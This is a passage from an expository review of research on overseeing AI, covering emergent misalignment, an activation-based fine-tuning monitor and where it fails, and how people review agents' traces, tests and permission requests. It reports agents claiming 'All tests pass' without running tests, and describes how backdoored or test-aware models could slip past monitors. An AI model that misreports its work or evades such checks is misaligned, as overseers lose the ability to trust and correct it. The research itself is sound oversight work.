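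Their probes also used axes chosen to detect particular failures. An overseer who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't be sure the discarded numbers are irrelevant.

### A narrower range of characters

A one-axis gauge shows where a model is among its possible characters, but training can also change the range of possible characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, studied models further trained on code with security holes. Such training can make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

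Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 characters to play and recorded its activations for each. They measured how many directions the characters effectively varied in, using the participation ratio. If λ₁ to λ_n are the variances along each independent direction, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_n)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_n²)

Suppose characters vary in three directions, each with a variance of 4. The ratio is 12² / 48 = 3. If training shrinks two of the variances to 1, the ratio falls to 6² / 18 = 2. If the third direction is the Assistant Axis, every character can keep the same reading on the gauge even though the variance in the other two directions has fallen by three quarters. Shifting all the characters by the same amount along that axis would change every reading but leave the ratio at 3.

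In the model's last layer, the ratio was 10.5 percent lower after training on the insecure code. The drop was about 7 percentage points larger than in a comparison model trained on secure code. The effect was small in most other layers, and the researchers trained the model only once on each kind of code.

The characters still gave different answers, even with fewer directions. Costa and Vicente had four models answer a moral questionnaire in character, and found that training on insecure code pushed the answers towards the ends of the scale. For GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end rose from 19 percent to 73 percent after training on insecure code, and to 48 percent after training on secure code. The characters' average answers moved further apart, but each character also became less consistent when asked the same question again.

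Costa and Vicente did not measure the Assistant Axis in these models, and it might have moved too. Their experiment shows that harmful training can change the arrangement of characters, which an overseer couldn't check with a position reading alone.

### Harmful training data with a lower "evil" reading

A company can also use persona vectors to screen training data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a case where the "evil" reading would have been a poor guide. They taught Qwen3.6-27B false facts one at a time, such as that Britain voted in 2016 to remain in the European Union.

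They made two datasets for each fact. For one, they instructed a model to base its answers on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described to the model a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training, so both datasets contained only questions and harmless-looking answers.

For all 12 facts in one test and 11 in another, the first dataset caused more misaligned answers to unrelated questions. But when the researchers projected the data for seven of the facts onto an "evil" direction, the first dataset had the lower reading on three. Anyone who used that reading to choose the less harmful dataset for those three facts would have picked the more harmful one.

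A sycophancy axis might have given a warning, since the more harmful dataset had a higher reading on it for all seven facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note, however, that this could simply reflect the instruction to assert the claim without qualification. When they trained models on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, the traits that shifted most were dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism. The failure was therefore visible on some axes, but someone had to choose those axes in advance.

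### Showing the readings to people

All these experiments tested measurements of models or data, not how people read a gauge. In a related experiment, reported in *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) showed persona readings to users. They asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional support chatbot. About half saw a circular chart predicting how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. The rest saw only definitions of the traits.

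People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more than those who didn't, with average trust ratings of 5.60 and 5.13 out of 7. They also rated the chart as very helpful. But they revised their instructions about as often as the others, ended up with similar chatbots, and felt no more able to predict unintended behaviour.

The extra trust could be a mild form of false reassurance, since nothing else suggested that the chatbots had improved, but the evidence is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the groups did not differ detectably in how much their trust changed from before the chat to after it. Karny and colleagues also note that a supportive chatbot is easy to design, so people may have had little reason to act on the chart. A harder test would give people a chatbot with a hidden fault and record whether those with the chart found it more often.

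## Seven readings against one during fine-tuning

When a chatbot drifts out of character, the change usually lasts no longer than the conversation, but training can change how a model behaves with every user. Companies often fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small set of examples. If the examples are bad, misbehaviour can spread to unrelated subjects, which is the emergent misalignment that Costa and Vicente studied. In June 2026 researchers introduced a monitor that checks for this during fine-tuning. They tested whether its seven readings of the model's activations work better than one.

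### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer in the training data was code with a security hole, without comment. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Its answers included suggestions that a bored user look for expired medicines to make themselves woozy, and that a user unhappy with their husband consider hiring a hitman. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent.

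Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports can also make a model broadly misaligned. But when Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching, the model did not become broadly misaligned. They suspect that the intent implied by the training examples matters as well as their content. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* links the effect to features inside the model that correspond to misaligned characters, including a toxic one.

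The models trained on insecure code generally still refused openly harmful requests. A dashboard that showed only their refusal rate on such requests could therefore show no problem even when a model recommended hiring a hitman.

Emergent misalignment is also hard to predict. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore has to check for it. The direct way is to ask the model many questions and have another AI grade the answers, but doing this throughout training is expensive.

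### From activations to a predicted rate

The monitor works on checkpoints, copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Before training starts, the researchers find seven directions in the model's activations, using a method similar to persona vector extraction. The directions correspond to honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence.

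At each checkpoint the model reads the same 115 neutral prompts. Some ask for technical explanations, some describe loneliness or a friend's betrayal, and a few press the model to agree with the user. The software averages the activations over all the prompts and compares the result with the average before training. If d is a trait's direction, with length 1, and h is the average activation, the reading for that trait is

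change = d · (h_now − h_start) / |h_start|

Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 4) before training and (3, 3) at the checkpoint. If the honesty direction were (0, 1), the honesty reading would be −1/5, or −0.2.

Prompts unrelated to the training data can show its effects because those effects extend beyond the training prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in similar directions on training and test prompts.

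The method also depends on each direction keeping its meaning as the model changes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives some evidence that this happens. The researchers took an honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B, trained a copy of the model on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, and then pushed the copy's activations along the original direction. The copy's score on an honesty test rose from 46 percent to as much as 79 percent, and its share of misaligned answers fell from 41 percent to between 21 and 24 percent. The direction still worked, but dishonesty was only part of the copy's misalignment.

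In its last step, the monitor uses a predictor to estimate from the seven changes how often the model now misbehaves, and it raises an alarm if the estimate is above 6 percent. To fit the predictor, the researchers needed checkpoints with a known rate of misbehaviour, so they asked each one 72 open-ended questions, such as what it would wish for. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned.

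A checkpoint counts as dangerous if at least five of its 72 answers are misaligned. With so few answers, the label is unreliable near the threshold. If a model's true rate of misaligned answers is 8 percent and the answers are independent, the test will label it safe about 31 percent of the time.

### The test on 468 checkpoints

The researchers used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted a separate predictor for each model on four training sets, then tested it on three others: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences. Three runs of each model on each new set, with 13 checkpoints per run, gave 468 checkpoints. Of these, 217 were dangerous, and none of those came from the number sequences.

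The researchers ran PCA on the seven changes to get a single reading for comparison. That reading, the main axis, accounted for 78.6 percent of the variance. They tested it and several other sets of readings with different predictors. The linear predictor uses a weighted sum of the readings. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the honesty reading has fallen by more than a certain amount.

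| Readings | Predictor | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Main axis only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Main axis only | Linear | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| One persona direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| One persona direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
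| Seven PCA axes of the full activations | Random forest | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| Seven PCA axes of the full activations | Linear | 18.0% | 2.0% |

With the random forest, the seven traits missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and the main axis missed 41. Having seven numbers was not enough by itself, since seven random directions missed 43.9 percent. Choosing the directions in which the activations changed most was not enough either, as the two bottom rows show. The total size of the change, like Q in a chemical plant, can show that something is different but not whether it is dangerous.

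Two of the runs had readings of about 0.49 on the main axis, but one model misbehaved in 4.0 percent of its answers and the other in 29.2 percent. A predictor that uses only this reading must either miss the dangerous model or raise a false alarm on the safe one. The two models' readings on the seven traits differed, so a predictor that used all seven could separate the runs.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions about extreme sports, once with reckless answers and once with safety-conscious answers to the same questions. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7 to 26 percent, compared with 0.5 percent or less for the safe ones. Harmless training could also shift the activations a lot, but the pattern across the seven traits again distinguished it from dangerous training.

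The size of the advantage is less certain than the table suggests. Of the main axis's 41 misses, 35 were on the Llama model. In the June version of the analysis, which used a 5 percent threshold and differed in other details, the main axis missed 4.9 percent and the seven traits missed 2.2 percent. The seven readings did better in both versions, but changes in the analysis took the main axis from slightly worse to ten times worse.

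Dangerous checkpoints were also unusually common in the test. The monitor raised 218 alarms, of which 213 were correct. If only 1 checkpoint in 100 were dangerous and the two error rates stayed the same, about a third of the alarms would be correct. The real proportion might be higher, because all five false alarms occurred during training on risky financial advice and none during the harmless number sequences.

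### Seven dials still need a reader

The linear rows of the table are the most relevant to a human overseer. Adding six readings to the main axis helped a linear predictor very little. The miss rate fell from 19.4 to 16.6 percent, and the false-alarm rate didn't change. The seven readings contained enough information to catch nearly every dangerous checkpoint, but a weighted sum of them could not capture it.

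Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of its answers if both its honesty and its harmlessness have fallen by 2 units, and in 2 percent otherwise. The best weighted sum for the four combinations gives these estimates:

| Fall in honesty | Fall in harmlessness | True rate | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | −2.5% |
| 2 | 0 | 2% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 15.5% |

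With the alarm set at 6 percent, the linear predictor flags both harmless models in the middle rows. A decision tree can classify all four models correctly by splitting on honesty first and harmlessness second.

An overseer looking at seven dials would have to combine the readings by eye. Someone who grows more worried with each dial that moves is roughly computing a weighted sum, and might do little better with seven dials than with one. An overseer could perhaps learn the dangerous combinations, but the random forest learned them from 156 labelled checkpoints for each model, and few people will get that much feedback. No people took part in the tests, so the software's low miss rate doesn't show how well people would read the dials.

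Fewer readings might be easier to interpret, but accuracy depended on which traits were kept. Readings for honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone gave the same number of errors as readings for all seven traits. Readings for harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness alone missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. The researchers had chosen both sets of three using two reasonable rules, without looking at the test data, so a designer could easily have picked the worse set.

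The labels on the dials could mislead people too. The researchers treat the seven traits as coordinates for detecting misalignment and don't claim each one measures the behaviour it is named after. An overseer who saw the honesty dial fall would naturally conclude that the model had started lying more, but the experiments did not test whether a lower honesty reading means more lying.

The seven readings also leave out most of what happens inside the model. In 2025 Anna Soligo and colleagues found directions that steer a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards emergent misalignment. In the June analysis, only 0.34 percent of the variance of those directions lay within the space of the seven traits, about as much as random directions could produce. The monitor seems to detect changes that accompany misalignment, but these changes may not occur in every misaligned model.

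The simplest solution is to show the overseer the predicted rate, but that reduces the display to one number again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, argues that a single rate hides how a model misbehaves. It cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. A company might respond differently to the two, even if both misbehaved in 20 percent of answers.

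### When the monitor needs recalibrating

Each result so far comes from a model and training method for which the researchers had fitted a predictor. They also changed these conditions.

| What changed | Missed without adjustment | Missed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Training updated all of the model's weights | 21.7% | 8.9% |
| A new model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 16.4% |
| An AI reworded the instructions used to find the directions | 8.8% | 4.6% |

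The main tests used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights and changes the activations much faster. The main-axis reading levelled off within 10 training steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA. The seven readings still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones fairly well, but the predictor's estimates were too low, so many dangerous checkpoints stayed under the 6 percent threshold. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 percent recovered most of them. But the researchers needed the test's own answers to find that threshold, so the 8.9 percent figure is a best case.

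The random forest, fitted on the four smaller models, missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints in the new Qwen model. It also raised no false alarms, so an overseer would have seen no warning at any point. The decision trees in a random forest cannot extrapolate beyond the examples they were fitted on, and the new model's changes fell outside that range. The linear predictor transferred better, missing 34.5 percent, although it had been far worse than the random forest on the original models. On another new model, Microsoft's Phi-4 14B, the monitor missed nothing even before refitting, and nobody could have known in advance which of the two results to expect.

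Longer training reversed the advantage of having more readings. In the June analysis, the researchers trained the four models on 5,000 examples instead of 1,000 and also gave the predictor the number of training steps. The predictor caught every dangerous checkpoint with either the main axis or the seven traits. But on harmless training, a linear-type predictor using the seven traits flagged 93 percent of Qwen's checkpoints and 33 percent of Gemma's, while one using the main axis flagged none of Qwen's and 3 percent of Gemma's. With more readings, the predictor had more ways to fit patterns that happened to separate its own examples.

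A more basic problem arises when the model is already misaligned before fine-tuning. The seven readings measure change since the start of training, so they all begin at zero, as they would for a healthy model. In the June analysis, researchers tested this on a Mistral model that already misbehaved in about 7 percent of its answers. The existing monitor missed 44 percent of the dangerous cases. Refitting it to the misaligned model did not restore normal use, because the starting rate of misbehaviour was already above the threshold and the alarm went off too often. The researchers advise first running a full behavioural test to confirm that the starting model is sound.

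The predictor also needs enough examples of dangerous checkpoints. When the researchers removed bad medical advice from the June calibration data and then tested the monitor on it, the monitor missed 85 percent of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. The remaining data contained too few examples of serious misalignment in those models. A company therefore has to deliberately train some copies of its model to misbehave before it can use the monitor, then repeat this when it changes the model or the training method.

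The researchers recommend running the monitor at every checkpoint and doing a full behavioural test whenever it raises an alarm. This saves money because the monitor only processes the prompts, without the model writing answers or another AI grading them. But a monitor that has gone out of calibration may never raise the alarm that would prompt the test. Fully testing a few random checkpoints, including some without alarms, would give the company a chance to detect this failure.

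### How much warning it gives

The median warning time was zero training steps, so the alarm typically came at the same checkpoint where the behavioural test first showed danger. Among 24 dangerous runs in the June analysis, the alarm came early in 6, at the same time in 13 and late in 5. When Llama was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the alarm came 13 steps early on average, but with subtly wrong professional advice it gave little or no warning. The monitor is better understood as a substitute for frequent testing that takes fewer resources than as a forecast.

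Monitoring a different behaviour might give earlier warning. *Emergent Misalignment*, a study that tested a Qwen model at every checkpoint, found that hallucination rose early during training on bad medical data, before malicious behaviour appeared. The result comes from one small model, and the study covered only medicine and mathematics.

### Hidden triggers and models that recognise tests

The researchers leave two kinds of misalignment outside their claims. The first is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a message contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can produce emergent misalignment of this kind. Neither the 115 neutral prompts nor the 72 test questions contain the trigger. The activations on the prompts may therefore look normal, and the checkpoint would be labeled "safe" based on its answers to the questions,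 so a monitor that raised no alarm would be counted as correct.

The second is a model that can detect when someone is testing it and behaves well during the test. Its answers to the 72 questions would look harmless even if it behaved badly elsewhere. If the seven readings changed, the evaluation would count the alarm as false, and a predictor fitted to such labels would learn to ignore the change. To test the monitor on backdoors, researchers would have to plant triggers themselves and label each checkpoint by how the model behaves when the trigger is present. For a model that recognises tests, they would first need another way to find out how it behaves when it doesn't detect one.

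## Reviewing AI agents from summaries and passed tests

When an AI agent finishes a job, its user usually sees a message about what it did, a trace of its steps, and perhaps a note that the tests passed. Most users never see the model's activations, but these reports are low-dimensional displays too. A coding agent may read 40 files and change 12 of them, and a test result reduces that work to "pass" or "fail". In 2026 several research groups tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes from displays like these.

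### Reading the full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

Magentic-UI shows a very full trace, including the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and browser screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent or take over the browser at any time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

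| Task | Attempts | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One of the two happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

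These errors were visible in the trace, but participants had to find them among a lot of repetitive text. In the pizza task, however, the trace itself was wrong. It recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. The participant could have caught this error by checking the cart, but not by reading the trace more carefully.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

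In the second study, participants came back to a task the agent had already finished and judged whether its answer was correct. Each answer came with one of three kinds of summary. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short explanation that cited a screenshot for each claim. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

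| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each kind of summary had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the errors paired with the list of requirements may have been easier to catch. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 errors caught out of 23, so six judgements separate the best summary from the worst. Participants also spent the longest with the list and went back to the full trace more often, so extra effort could explain some of its advantage.

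Participants' explanations of their mistakes suggest why a flowchart might do badly. Many who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart might show that the agent opened the right website, found the price page and did the sum, but it would look the same if the agent had read the price from the wrong row. A display of steps doesn't show this error, whereas a requirement such as "uses the price for a five-year-old" directs the reader to it.

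The list of assumptions also showed participants what the agent had not done, including which options it had not considered. One participant ranked this summary first because it was the only one that showed what the agent had been unable to find.

The list had a serious weakness, though, because the researchers wrote all the summaries by hand and repeated any errors in the trace. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, they ticked it. A reader who took the ticks as an independent check would have been trusting the agent's own account.

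### A faster review with more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best parts of these summaries into one interface. It listed requirements and assumptions, and clicking one took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot in the trace. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant an unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted a requirement.

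Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
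|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

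The intervals are very wide because there were so few participants. Only the last one excludes zero, and only barely. The rise in confidence among people who were wrong is therefore the best-supported result in the table, but its true size could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both the ordinary trace and the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected when they had only the trace. An overseer looking for failures would have missed 46 percent of them either way, but would have felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted when using the new interface.

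The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false reassurance. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. One participant accepted the results because the plan, requirements and assumptions made sense.

Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. Several said they would not go to so much trouble in everyday life, so the interface might have a larger effect there, whether helpful or harmful.

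### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, and the results look more objective than a summary. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the tests pass but the code is wrong. They analysed the work of 36 people with at least basic Python skills, who each had six short tasks. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants had to get it through a set of automatic checks before handing it over.

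In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two it was wrong, the checks failed, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two the code was wrong but passed the checks, which the researchers call a silent defect.

One task was to work out a member's bill. Refunds should have reduced the total, but the agent's code ignored them. Suppose someone tries the code on three small bills:

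| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The agent's code passes the first two tests, just as correct code would, and it would pass a thousand more that used only approved and cancelled charges. A set of tests is a projection of the program, and this defect shows up only in tests that include a refund.

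Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. A manager who rechecked only the work that reviewers felt unsure about would have left most of the missed defects in place.

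The researchers had warned everyone at the start that the checks were basic and that code could pass them but still fail a requirement. This general warning was not enough, as with the analysts who read two-dimensional maps.

Few participants relied on the checks alone. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something more, such as running an example or reading the code. The researchers followed each case to see where it went wrong:

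| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total fixed to 28. The largest drop was between the first two rows. Many participants reran the example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five cases, they had the evidence but didn't realise that it showed a defect.

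Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to the repair itself. When they succeeded, they spent a larger share of the time not typing (62 percent against 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They did not type faster or move the cursor more. An employer would therefore learn little about who was reviewing well from how busy reviewers looked at the keyboard.

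Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. People with more experience with AI agents did no better than others. The overall figure also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75 percent of them in the billing task and only 8 percent in another.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

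If passing checks make people relax, a failed check might make them more alert. When silent defects came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50 percent). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9 percent). The difference was statistically significant and remained so after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

A single success undoing the effect of a failure would fit the laboratory research on complacency, but the second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The overall figures also don't fit this explanation well. Participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40 percent of those that came after one. If a failure made people careful for a while and the effect then wore off, the second group's rate should have fallen back to about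 39 percent, not to 9 percent. Either a success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at first, or chance played a large part in the low rate.

The evidence that feedback helped is stronger. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defects more often. Practice probably explains some of the gain, but the result resembles Bahner's finding that people check automation better once they have seen it give wrong answers.

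### What agents leave out of their reports

A developer who leaves a coding agent to work often comes back to a message from the agent about what it did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with the agents' recorded actions, using 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects. The surrounding software logs each action automatically, so the agent doesn't write the log.

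In a typical session the agent took 59 actions and made four claims in its final report. Across the 5,115 sessions with both a usable report and a log, the reports mentioned 9.4 percent of the actions on average. The researchers also gave an AI model each report on its own and asked it to list the types of action the agent must have taken, such as reading files or running commands. The lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match with the log.

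A short report has to leave things out, and few developers want to read about every file an agent opened. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions, so a busy reader can't use a report's completeness to decide which sessions to check more closely.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether an agent's reports resemble its plans more than its actions. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types. To score how well a report matches the plan or the log, they found the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences and divided its length by the number of steps in the report. They measured drift as the report's score against the plan minus its score against the log.

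Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it and then reads another file, but it reports reading, editing and testing. All three reported steps match the plan and two match the log, so the drift is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift was zero, so reports did not favour the plan in general. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Some of this correlation may come from how the measures are calculated, because a log with no test run counts both as further from the plan and as a worse match for a report that mentions testing. If the pattern is real, a report is most likely to follow the plan when the agent has departed from it,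 which is when a reader most needs to know what the agent did.

Some reports also contained statements that the log did not support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched test files but never ran a test. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, although the log contained no command to do so. A reader would have had to search the log to find either problem.

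This study doesn't establish how common such statements are. An AI model judged 35.3 percent of the claims unsupported, but it agreed with a human on only 56 percent of a sample of 99 claims. When they disagreed, the model had usually judged the agent's claims too favorably. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the rate. Most of the sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code, and all involved programming, so agents that do other work may report differently.

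### Displays that helped

Two other groups had more success with displays of agents' work. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, built VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, five with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary text log. They got 95 percent right and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace, compared with 76 percent and 100 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

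The diagram is a kind of flowchart, the format that came last in the Microsoft study. Unlike the flowchart in that study, VibeTrace's diagram is based on the logged actions instead of the agent's description of them. It also colours failed steps red, and clicking on a step opens its full record. In one example, a user clicked on three red steps in a long run and found that two had failed because the agent lacked permission to write files.

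The bigger difference is in what participants had to do. Yan and colleagues asked people what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Someone asked where an error is already knows there is one, whereas the Microsoft participants had to decide whether anything was wrong. VibeTrace shows a failed step in red. If an agent reads a price from the wrong row, every step succeeds, so the diagram contains no red. The experiment is good evidence that VibeTrace helps people understand a run and trace visible failures, but it provides much less evidence about silent ones.

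Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, changed when people review the work as well as what they see. Their agent, Pista, pauses whenever it changes the data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula it used and the cells that formula reads and fills. The user can ask a question, correct that step, or try a different approach without losing the first one. Sixteen people did one task with Pista and another with a version of the agent that finished the task without pausing and then wrote a summary.

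| Measure | One go, then a summary | Pista |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Share of the task completed correctly | 50% | 53% |
| Relevant points in participants' explanations of the agent's work | 2.94 | 4.38 |

Only the last row is strong evidence (p = 0.015). The difference in the first row is about one more problem found in every three sessions. The researchers report no significance test for it, and the count includes problems that the tool pointed out. Participants clearly understood more of what the agent had done, but their finished spreadsheets were about equally good.

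Pista's use of formulas is still a promising idea. If an agent fills 500 cells with the same lookup formula, the user can check that one formula instead of 500 values. Most summaries omit information, but the formula fully determines how the agent calculated each cell. A reader can find a mistake in the logic that would be hard to see in the results. An odd entry in the data could produce a wrong value even if the formula is right, so the user would also need to check some cells.

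Participants also trusted Pista more. One said that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work. Sabouri and colleagues argue that this trust was justified because people had followed the work as it happened. They may be right, but the study did not compare how much people trusted correct and incorrect results. Because success rates were so similar, some of the extra trust could be the same misplaced confidence that the Microsoft researchers measured.

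### What approval rates reveal

Many coding agents also pause to ask the user for permission. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. Anthropic takes such rates as a sign of approval fatigue.

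A high approval rate is consistent with users approving requests without reading them, but also with careful review of mostly harmless requests. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. A user who reads every request and rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9 percent, while a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100 percent. We can't tell from a 97 percent approval rate whether users read the requests, because the rate depends mainly on how many requests they had some reason to refuse.

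Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. So people do object when there is more to decide. But a user may reject a plan because they want something different, even if they found nothing wrong with it.

The rates, including the 97 percent, also leave out actions that never led to a permission request. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

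Measuring attention directly requires knowing which requests people should refuse. Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind, similar in principle to the planted weapons in airport X-rays. An outside company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, a permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

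Ordinary users refuse 3 percent of all requests, most of which are presumably safe. If the testers had similar habits, those who saw the dangerous command early were noticing something about it, while those who saw it after 50 requests refused it at close to the usual rate for any request.

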